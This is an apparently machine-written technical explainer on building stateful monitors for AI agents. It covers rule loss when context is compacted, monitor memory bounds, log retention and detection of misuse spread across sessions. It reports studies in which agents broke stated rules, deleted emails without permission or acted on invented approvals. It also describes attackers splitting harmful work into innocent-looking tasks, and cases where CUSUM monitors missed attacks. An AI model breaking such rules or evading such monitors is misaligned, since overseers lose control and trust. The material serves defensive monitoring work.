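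Permissions need the opposite treatment, because a saved permission may no longer be valid. When *Agent libOS* starts a new agent from a checkpoint, it rechecks the saved permissions and removes any that have expired or been revoked. For R1, before accepting a restored approval, the monitor should likewise check whether anyone withdrew it after the checkpoint.

When a rule changes, the saved state may not contain the data the new version needs. Lowering R2's limit from 10,000 to 8,000 euros is easy, because the monitor has the last seven days' payments. Extending the rule's window to 14 days is harder, because the monitor has deleted the payments from the second week back. It can rebuild the longer list from the log if the log goes back far enough. Otherwise, the monitor should treat a total below the limit as undecided until it has observed 14 full days.

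The company also has to choose which version of a rule covers obligations that are already pending. If it shortens R3's deadline from 72 to 24 hours and applies the change to pending obligations, a login created two days earlier immediately becomes overdue. Storing the rule's version with each obligation lets the company keep the original deadline for older logins.

### Compaction and rules in the agent's context

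Companies also give agents rules in plain language, in a message or a memory file, and rely on the agent to follow them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to such rules when compaction replaces the older text with a summary. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did ordinary work until the context was long enough to compact, and a user asked for something the rule forbade. A program, rather than another model, checked the agent's tool call, for instance by looking at the recipient's address.

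Nine tasks and seven models, with three runs of each combination, gave 189 runs per condition:

| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule stated | 47% |
| Rule visible in the full context | 0% |
| Same rule, after one compaction | 30% |

The average combines very different rates across models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs after compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none.

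Most of the difference came from whether the summary kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not. Some of these runs came from the adversarial part of the study, but the rates were almost the same, 0% and 40%, in a smaller check of 81 compaction runs in which three models judged each summary.

Chen also edited the summaries to test whether the missing rule caused the breaches, which a comparison alone can't show. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that left it out, and in none once Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Exchanging summaries between models also suggested that violations depend on the summary. All three agents tested had violation rates between 7% and 13% when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, but GLM-5.1's rate reached 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek.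 A company that tests only how well its agent follows rules could therefore miss problems caused by the model that writes the summaries.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a secret key, which models often follow without instructions. R1 to R4 are all company rules, and no model could infer a limit of 10,000 euros per week without being given it. Violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

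Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, and loosening it reduced the damage. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and 7% of runs broke it. With a 15-word limit, 23% of summaries kept the rule and 28% of runs broke it. Existing software can also lose rules. With LangMem's standard summarising component, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs.

Two studies with other designs also found that summaries drop rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated a February 2026 incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted emails although its user had told it to confirm first. They told their agent to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. It deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. In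 longer tests with mostly small models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on programming tasks that took hours. The tasks had three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints. The loss depended heavily on the model, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Task scores were a poor sign of lost rules, because the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how often the software compacted the context. The study does not show that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating it observed began before the first compaction.

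In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements for the product, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a product requirement by reading its own files, but an instruction such as "ask before deleting" may exist only in the conversation.

### Putting the rule back

The remedy in Chen's study is to store the rule outside the text that software compacts, reinsert it word for word after each compaction, and check that it is still there. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and used about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per compaction. Agents with the reinserted rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context. A system message that the software never compacts worked equally well against ordinary compaction,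 but rules that come from users or documents during the work aren't automatically added to that message.

Software can preserve rules only after they have been identified. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any standing instruction to a separate list. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. In two-choice questions about what to do next, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

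An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the email test, repeating the rule right after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The monitor should therefore store R1 to R4 in its own configuration, where neither compaction nor the agent can change them, and check the agent's actions whether or not the rules are still in the agent's context.

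### Summaries that invent approvals

A summary can also contain permissions or restrictions that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models office tasks with an exact record of what they were allowed to do. At compaction, each model wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of that model continued from the summary alone. On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by one model and 2.4% by the other contained an unsupported restriction. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

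In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary wrongly described the approval as valid once a maintenance window opened. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text. Across two sets of tests, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. However, Chu decided to pool those sets only after seeing results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The evidence that restrictions invented in a summary change behaviour is weaker, since the main planned test found no significant effect.

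A false approval in a summary could also hide a breach of R1, which is another reason for the monitor to take approvals only from recorded events. Adding the correct facts to a faulty summary does not reliably fix it. After Chu planted a false approval, appending the true permissions reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions only from 53 to 42 of 142.

Changing the instructions prevented most invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original prompt with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only if the written rules are complete.

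### Losing count in a long conversation

Even without compaction, a language model may fail to keep track of a changing total. This matters for R2 if the company uses a model as its monitor and lets it read everything. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar records. Each turn reported changes and asked a question with an exact answer. When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder.

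In a second version, a program calculated the current state and gave the model only that state and the new message. Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. This version differs from the first in several ways at once, since the program's input is shorter, contains none of the model's earlier mistakes and is always correct. A summary written by the model itself would probably help less.

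The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind current ones. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the harder questions were too easy for it, so today's best models may keep count for much longer. There is still little reason to make a model remember R2's total when a few lines of code can add up the payments and save the result.

The models' answers gave little sign of the decline. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became more similar in wording, with the similarity score rising from 0.94 to 0.98. A company therefore could not rely on consistent answers to show that a model acting as monitor still had the right total. It would have to compare the model's figure with one calculated from the payment log.

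## Keeping the monitor's memory bounded

A monitor that saves its state after every event has to keep that state small enough to store, search and reload. Some rules need one bit of state however long the agent works, but others need a growing record of every file the agent has saved.

The minimum memory a monitor needs depends on how many different pasts it has to distinguish. Suppose the company has 300 suppliers, each with or without a current approval, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Any two combinations differ on at least one supplier, which the agent may pay under one combination but not the other. The monitor therefore needs a different state for each combination, which takes at least 300 bits in any design. By the same reasoning, the monitor can safely discard any fact that could not affect a verdict, whatever the agent does next.

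### Past-time rules in a few bits

In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu turn a past-time rule without data or clock times into a short program that uses a fixed amount of memory. They developed the method at NASA for testing software. The memory stays fixed because a past-time operator only needs information from one step back. For example, "¬withdraw S approve" holds now if an approval arrives now, or if it held at the previous event and no withdrawal arrives now.

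Take a simplified R1 for a single supplier, without the 24-hour limit but with withdrawals:

pay → (¬withdraw S approve)

This formula has six parts that can be true or false: the whole formula, "pay", the "since" clause, "¬withdraw", "withdraw" and "approve". The basic program keeps two arrays, *pre* and *now*, with one bit for each part. At every event it fills in *now*, starting with the smallest parts and ending with the whole formula, and reads *pre* wherever an operator refers to the previous event. It then copies *now* into *pre*. If the parts are numbered from 0 to m, the arrays take 2(m + 1) bits, or 12 here.

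The program never uses most of the bits in *pre*. It needs only the one for the "since" clause, b, which it updates like this:

new b = approve or (old b and not withdraw)

On a short trace, the update gives:

| Event | b after the event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager approves the supplier | 1 | |
| Agent writes to the supplier | 1 | |
| Agent pays | 1 | Rule holds |
| Manager withdraws the approval | 0 | |
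| Agent pays | 0 | Violation |
| Manager approves the supplier again | 1 | |
| Agent pays | 1 | Rule holds |

After a million more events, b would still be one bit, and the monitor would have to carry only that bit through a restart. In Havelund and Roşu's example, the memory needed for a formula with nine parts and three temporal operators drops from 18 bits to 3. In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu gives a general version whose memory is proportional to the number of past-time operators. But the memory needed depends on the notation, and Roşu also proves that regular expressions with a "not" operator can require memory that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the expression.

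### Future-time rules

Rules about the future can need far larger monitors. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, build one automaton for the rule and one for its negation. Both are nondeterministic, meaning they can be in several states at once, and each can be exponentially larger than the rule's formula. An ordinary automaton is in one state at a time, so converting to one requires a separate state for every possible set of the old states, which adds a second exponential. In the worst case, the number of states grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. That expression is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Some rules need monitors of roughly this size, so no construction can avoid the growth in every case.

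Monitors for everyday rules are usually much smaller. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. The monitor for this rule has three states: undecided, satisfied and violated. A monitor for the rule that the agent must not pay anyone before the first budget approval would have the same three states.

Their software also avoids the second exponential. It stores the current set of states and calculates the next one when an event arrives, instead of listing every possible set in advance. A nondeterministic automaton with 20 states has 1,048,576 possible sets, but recording the current one takes only 20 bits.

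Deadlines help too. In *Monitor Circuits for LTL with Bounded and Unbounded Future*, Finkbeiner and Kuhtz split a rule so that only the parts without a time bound contribute to the exponential growth. They found that these parts are often very small in practice. R3's 72-hour deadline, which makes the rule possible to violate, therefore also reduces the memory needed to monitor it, although a long deadline still uses memory if the monitor counts it in small steps. For rules with time limits, Thati and Rosu (2005) give a monitor whose memory can grow exponentially with the size of the formula but does not depend on the length of the trace.

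### State explosion

State explosion often comes from combining many simple obligations. Suppose the agent manages 20 temporary logins, each either live or revoked. A single automaton that covers all of them needs a state for every combination, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. It also needs a table that gives the next state for each state and kind of event. Each login has two kinds of event, becoming live and being revoked, so there are 40 in total. At four bytes per entry, the table takes 168 MB. For 30 logins, the automaton has over a billion states and the table takes 258 GB.

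If the monitor tracks each login separately, it needs 20 or 30 bits, and each event changes one of them. The combined automaton's current state would fit in the same space, but the list of all its possible states is enormous, so many monitors compute the next state only when they need it.

Obligations can't always be monitored separately. Suppose a second rule forbids the agent to revoke any login within five days of creating it. This rule and R3 together make a breach certain as soon as the agent creates a login. Two separate monitors would both report "undecided" until the 72 hours ran out, since the agent could still satisfy either rule on its own. A combined monitor could report the conflict immediately.

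Missing evidence can also make obligations depend on each other. If a damaged log shows that the agent revoked one of two logins but not which, marking both as "unknown" loses the fact that exactly one is still live. Cimatti and colleagues use belief states, which can preserve this fact because they record which combinations of live and revoked logins are possible. In the worst case, this takes one bit per combination, or 131 kB for 20 logins and 137 GB for 40.

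Other connections take little memory to track. For example, if the agent must revoke logins in the order it created them, the monitor's state has to include that order. Twenty logins have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but the monitor only has to store the actual one, which fits in a simple queue.

### Rules that range over payees, files and users

R1 to R4 all contain variables, so none of them can be monitored with a fixed number of bits. The monitor has to store data for each payee, credential or file, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

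| Kind of rule | What the monitor stores | What makes the memory grow |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time, without data or clock | One bit per temporal operator | Only a longer rule |
| Future-time, without data or clock | The set of current automaton states | Only a longer rule, but possibly exponentially |
| R1 | Latest approval time for each payee | Payees approved in the last 24 hours |
| R2 | Each payment's payee, amount and time | Payments in the last 7 days |
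| R3 | Each live credential and its deadline | Credentials that nobody has revoked |
| R4 | Every file that holds restricted data | The agent's whole working life |

A monitor's memory growth can also depend on how the monitor works. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) compares a monitor that rewrites its formula after each event with one based on automata, using random traces of 100 events. For some rules, the rewritten formula could grow while the automata stayed about the same size. For one rule, both tended to grow until an awaited event arrived, which might never happen. A monitor would tend to grow in the same way if an agent had many unfulfilled duties.

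Careful wording of a rule can limit the number of records. R4 mentions a file f and a recipient r, but the monitor needs only one record per file, because it can check whether the recipient is outside the company when the agent sends the email. With 500 restricted files and 200 outside addresses, that means 500 records instead of the 100,000 needed to cover every pair. A rule that the agent may send each file to each recipient only once would need a record for each pair.

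### Storing a summary instead of the history

The same problem arises in databases. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) shows how to check rules about a database's past without storing all its earlier versions. The method keeps the historical information a rule needs in an auxiliary table, which it updates whenever the database changes. For the simplified R1, that table would list the payees whose approval still stands. A payee would be added when approved and removed when the approval is withdrawn.

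The encoding deliberately loses information, so the table doesn't show how often a manager approved a supplier or in what order the approvals came. In a published review of the paper, Pokorny points out that the encoding therefore can't be used to answer general questions about the past, and that any lossless encoding needs arbitrarily more space. The company still needs the log for any rule it adds or changes later.

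*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) extended Chomicki's approach to a larger class of rules, including ones with deadlines. For a past-time operator with a time limit, the monitor stores each matching value with its age. At each new event, it adds new matches with age 0, increases the other ages by the time since the last event, and deletes any value that is too old or no longer meets the condition.

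Under R1, the monitor adds the supplier to the table with age 0 when the manager approves it at 16:40. When the agent pays at 09:10 the next morning, the age is 16 hours and 30 minutes, so the payment passes. After 16:40 that day, the entry is too old, and the monitor deletes it at the next event. If the manager withdraws the approval, the monitor deletes the entry immediately.

MonPoly, the tool that Kekatos and colleagues used on recorded agent runs, works this way. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a rule similar to R2 as an example. No user may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars in 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 dollars on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 dollars on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60. The first withdrawal no longer counts by day 60, so MonPoly raises no alarm.

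MonPoly accepts operators that refer to the future only if they have a time limit. It would accept R3 but reject a version without the 72-hour limit. It also delays evaluation until it has read the events that could affect the answer, so it must keep intermediate results until then. A monitor written specifically for R3 could delete a login's record as soon as the agent revoked that login.

### Windows need a limit on the rate of events

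A time window alone does not bound memory. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes a thousand payments a minute, R2's seven-day list will hold about ten million of them. According to the 2017 paper, MonPoly's memory can, in the worst case, grow polynomially with the trace it has read.

The missing assumption is a limit on how many events can happen in a given time. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) shows that, with such a limit, a window of fixed length has a maximum number of events, so a monitor can work in bounded memory. If the payment tool refuses more than 100 payments in any 24 hours, R2's list will never hold more than about 700. The company has to enforce that limit in the tool, because an assumption about how an agent normally behaves may fail exactly when the monitor is needed.

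For some rules, the monitor can also combine events inside the window. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) found that MonPoly scaled badly on a "since" rule because it stored every relevant occurrence in the window. The tool Reelay instead stores the periods during which the rule will hold and merges those that overlap. Suppose an automatic system renews a supplier's approval every minute. Storing each renewal would produce 1,440 entries after a day. But each renewal permits payments for the next 24 hours, so the periods overlap and can be stored as one period with a start and an end. R2's events can't be merged this way because the amounts leave the total at different times.

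Large logs can also be divided among many monitors. In a study with Google, researchers cut a log of over 26 billion events from two years into slices and used MonPoly to check each slice separately. R2 suits this method well because one supplier's payments don't affect another supplier's total.

### Discarding values that can no longer matter

Some rules have no window, so the monitor needs another basis for deleting records. Under R3, revoking a credential ends its obligation, and the monitor can then delete the record as long as the credential's identifier will not be reused. If the login service does reuse identifiers, a late copy of the old revocation could appear to close the new login. Giving each login a unique number prevents this.

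Parametric monitors create a small monitor for each payee, file or combination of values that a rule mentions. Java detects when a program can no longer reach an object, and a parametric monitor can then delete every small monitor that needed an event involving that object. Files and suppliers have no equivalent, so the company's software has to record explicitly when somebody deletes a file or closes a supplier's account. Under R4, the monitor must keep the record if a copy of the file survives elsewhere.

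DejaVu, a tool for past-time rules over data, gives each value a short binary code and stores sets of codes in a compressed diagram. When a value can no longer affect the verdict, DejaVu can reuse its code. Kekatos and colleagues note that DejaVu supports time windows only with a timed extension, so the standard version would suit R4 better than R1 or R2.

Deleting old data can make a monitor faster as well as reduce its memory use. In a test described in *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020), a monitor that queried a stored history found problems more slowly than another monitor, MonPoly. It became faster than MonPoly once it began deleting history it no longer needed.

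Sometimes the monitor can drop a whole rule, as Ferrando and Cardoso's tool does when it gives up on one. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that if the company only needs to detect violations, the monitor can stop earlier, as soon as no finite continuation could prove one. Without its deadline, R3 would meet this condition before the first event, so the monitor would need no memory for it.

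### Stream monitors with constant memory

A stream monitor reads a series of values and calculates new series from it. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives the example of a monitor that tracks a computer's workload. The monitor keeps a total of the last three values by adding each new value and subtracting the one that drops out, and it raises an alarm if the total exceeds 15. It needs to store only the total and the last few values, however long the computer runs.

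For R2, the monitor could similarly store one payment total per day for each payee. It would add today's payments to the window's total and subtract those of the day that had left the window. The memory needed per payee would stay constant, but the result would be exact only for whole calendar days.

Missing values make it harder to keep memory constant. In a longer version of the example, the first load is unknown but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. If the monitor tracks only ranges, its total after the fourth value is between 12 and 20, so it can't determine whether the load has exceeded the limit. If it uses a symbol for the unknown value, the symbol cancels out when that value leaves the window, and the total is exactly 16.

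More missing values mean more symbols. Kallwies and colleagues proved that a monitor can summarise these symbols in constant memory, without losing precision, for rules that use only true-or-false values and for rules that use only sums. When a rule mixes the two, as R2 does by comparing a sum with a limit, full precision may require memory that grows with the trace. If amounts are often missing from the log, the company may have to accept some "undecided" verdicts to keep memory fixed.

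### Sizing a refund rule

The purchasing agent has so few suppliers that R1 to R3 would fit on any computer. A customer-service agent gives a better idea of the memory needed at scale. Suppose the company has 200,000 customers and allows each at most 50 refunds in any 30 days.

An exact monitor needs only the times of each customer's last 50 refunds. When another refund arrives, the monitor looks at the oldest of the 50 stored times. If it lies within the last 30 days, the new refund is at least the fifty-first in the window and breaks the rule. Otherwise the monitor overwrites the oldest time with the new one. With eight bytes per timestamp, the memory is

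200,000 × 50 × 8 bytes = 80 MB.

Alternatively, the monitor can count each customer's refunds per day, using 30 two-byte counters:

200,000 × 30 × 2 bytes = 12 MB.

These figures exclude the customer numbers and the database's own overhead. The counters could be reduced further to one byte each, since a counter can stop at 51, which is enough to show a breach. The total would then fall to 6 MB.

Daily counters can give the wrong total at the edge of the window. Suppose a customer receives 30 refunds at 18:00 on day 1 and 25 more at 09:00 on day 31. All 55 fall within 29 days and 15 hours, so they break the rule. But on day 31 the counters cover days 2 to 31 and show only 25, so the monitor misses the breach.

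A thirty-first counter prevents such misses, and with two-byte counters the total rises only to 12.4 MB. However, the extra counter can cause false alarms. If the first group arrives at 09:00 on day 1 and the second at 18:00 on day 31, the counters add them together even though they are more than 30 days apart. When the counters raise an alarm, the company can check the exact times in the log, which gives the right answer without keeping 80 MB in active memory.

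Both designs use far less memory than giving the history to a language model as text. If every customer had 50 refunds and each refund took 100 tokens to describe, the text would be a billion tokens long.

### What a monitor with limited memory can enforce

Some monitors have a strict memory limit, for instance because they run on a small device or inside the agent's own process. Security researchers have studied what such monitors can still enforce. In a 2004 paper on access control, Philip Fong examined monitors that record which kinds of event have happened, but not their order or number. Tracking 20 kinds of event this way takes 20 bits.

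That is enough to enforce some useful rules, such as blocking every email to an outside address once the agent has opened the customer database. The monitor can't enforce R1 if approvals can be withdrawn, because "approve, then withdraw" and "withdraw, then approve" leave the same record, although only the second permits a payment. It can't enforce R2 either, because one payment and a hundred payments also leave the same record.

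Chamseddine Talhi, Nadia Tawbi and Mourad Debbabi later studied monitors whose record of the past has a fixed maximum size, and classified security policies by whether such monitors can enforce them. A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on what it stores in that limited space. If it keeps the last 100 events in full, it loses an approval after 100 routine messages, which might take only ten minutes. If it instead stores one approval time per payee, the same space could cover many suppliers for the full 24 hours.

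### When the memory fills up

Even a well-designed monitor may run out of memory, either because of an unexpected rush of work or because someone is deliberately filling it. Deleting the oldest entries first is a poor policy because a burst of trivial events can push out the record of a restricted file. The company should decide beforehand which records to delete first, since losing an approval causes a false alarm, while losing a total, prohibition or duty hides a breach.

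The monitor can often compress its state so that the only errors this causes are false alarms. For R2, it can merge two payments to the same supplier and give them the later date. If the agent paid 200 euros on day 2 and 300 on day 4, the monitor stores 500 euros on day 4. The total is then 200 euros too high between day 9 and day 11, but never too low.

For R4, the monitor can replace its list of files with a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item may be in a set. The filter finds every item added to it, but sometimes reports a match for an item that was never added. A million 32-byte file fingerprints take 32 MB, while a Bloom filter with 10 bits per file takes 1.25 MB and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless files. An ordinary Bloom filter doesn't support removing items, so it suits rules like R4, whose records rarely expire.

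R3 has less room for compression, because the monitor needs each login's identity and deadline. Instead, when the table is nearly full, the company can have the software refuse to create another login until the agent revokes an old one. This interrupts the agent's work, but an agent with thousands of live logins probably needs attention anyway.

Separate quotas for each supplier, user or session stop one source from filling the monitor's memory. Open duties and prohibitions should have a reserved area that routine events can't enter, and a buffer of suspicious prompts needs the same protection. Quotas work only if the monitor can tell sources apart, so an outsider who can open many accounts may still use up a shared limit.

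If the monitor loses information, it should record when and for whom. Suppose it drops some of a supplier's payments at 14:00 on day 12. A total below the limit is then undecided until a full window has passed, at 14:00 on day 19, just as when a rule's window grows. A total above the limit is still a breach, since the missing payments would only increase it. For R3 and R4, the uncertainty lasts until someone rebuilds the state from the log.

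### How long the logs last

A monitor that has lost its state can rebuild it only from logs that still exist. Suppose a rule covers a window of W days and the company keeps its log for L days. If L is at least W, the monitor can recover all of its state for that rule. If L is shorter, the monitor recovers the last L days and has to run for another W − L days before it covers the full window. With a 90-day rule and 30-day logs, its totals are incomplete for 60 days.

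R3 and R4 have no such fixed window. A forgotten login may stay live for a year, and the agent may email a restricted file long after the event that created the file is gone from the log. The monitor should therefore keep its records of these logins and files in its saved state, even after the company deletes the original log entries, and back them up separately.

How long to keep structured events usually depends more on law and contracts than on storage costs. The Google logs took up 0.4 terabytes for 26 billion events, or about 15 bytes each.

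Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Buying office supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would probably not cover the purchasing agent, but they could cover an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness.

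The original Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A company should check the amended text for its own system before relying on the original date.

Six months is more than enough for R1 and R2, but a rule about yearly spending would need a longer record. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Refund counters and approval times are still personal data if they refer to an identifiable customer or manager, but they reveal much less than full conversations, so the company may be able to justify keeping them for longer.

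AI providers' own records are a weak substitute for the company's log. In 2025, under its standard terms for developers, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic's terms that year allowed it to keep content that broke its usage policy for up to two years, much longer than it could keep ordinary content. Such terms differ between products and change often, so what a provider keeps, and for how long, depends on the current contract.

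A 30-day limit would leave no margin for the refund rule. If the monitor crashed and staff took two days to repair it, the provider would have deleted its records of the first two days of the window that applied at the time of the crash. The provider's records might also lack the bank's confirmations and the managers' approvals, which pass through other systems. A provider that monitors its own service has the same problem with long histories. Once it has deleted a conversation, it can judge how that conversation contributed to a later violation only from whatever summary or label its monitor kept.

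## Detecting harm divided among sessions and accounts

Once a monitor has linked the right events and kept its state, it can check R1 to R3 by comparing times and adding up amounts, but some harm breaks no exact rule. Suppose someone writing to the purchasing agent as a supplier asks who approves payments. Two weeks later they ask how large an invoice must be to need a second signature, and after that, when the finance manager will be on holiday. Ordinary suppliers ask these questions too, but someone who had all three answers could use them to prepare a fraud, and no single session would show it.

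*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a real case on a much larger scale. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers gave Claude separate technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", without revealing their wider purpose. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions.

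At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, a rate that investigators could notice. Some break-ins still succeeded before investigators detected the operation, and a slower one would have stood out less.

### Adding up weak evidence

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, combines many weak signs into one number. Each session first gets a score that compares two explanations:

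score = ln ( probability of such a session under misuse ÷ probability under ordinary use )

A session that is 2.2 times as common among misusers as among ordinary users scores about 0.8, and one that is half as common scores about −0.7. The monitor keeps a number W for each user, which starts at zero, and updates it after every session:

W = max(0, W + score)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and scores that average 0.8, the alarm comes in the seventh session:

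| Session | Score | W if the monitor keeps it | W if every session starts from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 5.6: alarm | 0.9 |

A monitor that wipes W at each boundary never raises an alarm here, however many more such sessions follow.

A total of 5.6 means that the seven sessions together are about 270 times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use. But if only one user in 10,000 is a misuser, the odds that this user is one are still about 1 to 37, so an alarm at this level justifies little more than a closer look.

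The "max" in the formula keeps past good behaviour from offsetting later misuse. Suppose a user has 50 ordinary sessions that score −0.5 each. Without the floor at zero, W would fall to −25, and it would then take 38 sessions scoring 0.8 to raise it to 5. With the floor, it takes seven. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the rule to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, equivalently defines W as the largest total over all possible starting points up to now. The rule therefore works even when the start of the misuse is unknown, which suits agents whose work has no clear start.

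*Many Steps into One* (2026) credits Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) with proving that the rule has the shortest worst-case delay among rules with the same rate of false alarms, provided the scores reflect the true probabilities. In practice, the scores come from an imperfect classifier, so this guarantee may not hold.

Ordinary sessions have to score below zero on average. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, points out that if the average is exactly zero, W can drift over the threshold even though nothing has changed. Suppose ordinary sessions score +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. W then reaches 5 after 110 sessions on average, or a little over two days for an agent that wakes every half hour. If only a third of ordinary sessions score +0.5 and the rest score −0.5, the first false alarm comes after 6,108 sessions on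 average, or about 127 days.

Scores can also share a cause. Seven sessions on one legitimate security project may all score 0.8 for the same innocent reason. They are then closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, so the figure of 270 is far too high. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in each score given the scores before it. Finally, monitoring the scores works only if misuse raises them. In an audit of 6,000 conversations, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a CUSUM monitor missed nearly nine in ten successful attacks and flagged more than one in seven clean conversations.

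The rule has worked better with scores taken from inside the model. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculated a risk score for each turn of a conversation from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On three benchmarks, its monitor raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave in to a harmful request, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guard models that judged each turn separately were late on all three benchmarks.

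Part of this lead came from a second component, which simulates how the conversation might continue when W is close to the threshold. Yan and colleagues credit that component with most of the early warning and CUSUM with limiting false alarms. They subtract the average benign score at each turn, so the adjusted scores in ordinary conversations average about zero. This causes few problems over nine turns, but a monitor that carries W for months would have to subtract more to avoid false alarms.

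### The last requests or the most suspicious ones

W measures the amount of evidence but not its content, so a model has to read some of a user's requests to judge whether they fit together into something harmful. The simplest monitor keeps the last k requests and shows them to a classifier.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a rolling window of fewer than 100 requests, because the classifier could not process more. The window worked well when about half of a user's requests belonged to a harmful task. It failed when harmless requests heavily outnumbered the harmful ones and pushed them out of the window.

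The researchers then kept each user's most suspicious requests instead. For every user the monitor:

1. scores each new request for harmfulness on its own;
2. keeps up to 30 requests with the highest scores, however old they are;
3. shows these to a second model, from most to least suspicious;
4. flags the user if that model sees a pattern of misuse, and refuses later requests.

If a user makes 400 requests and eight of them belong to a harmful task, a window of the last 100 requests will hold about two of the eight. A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring requests can hold all eight, provided each scores higher than most of the harmless ones.

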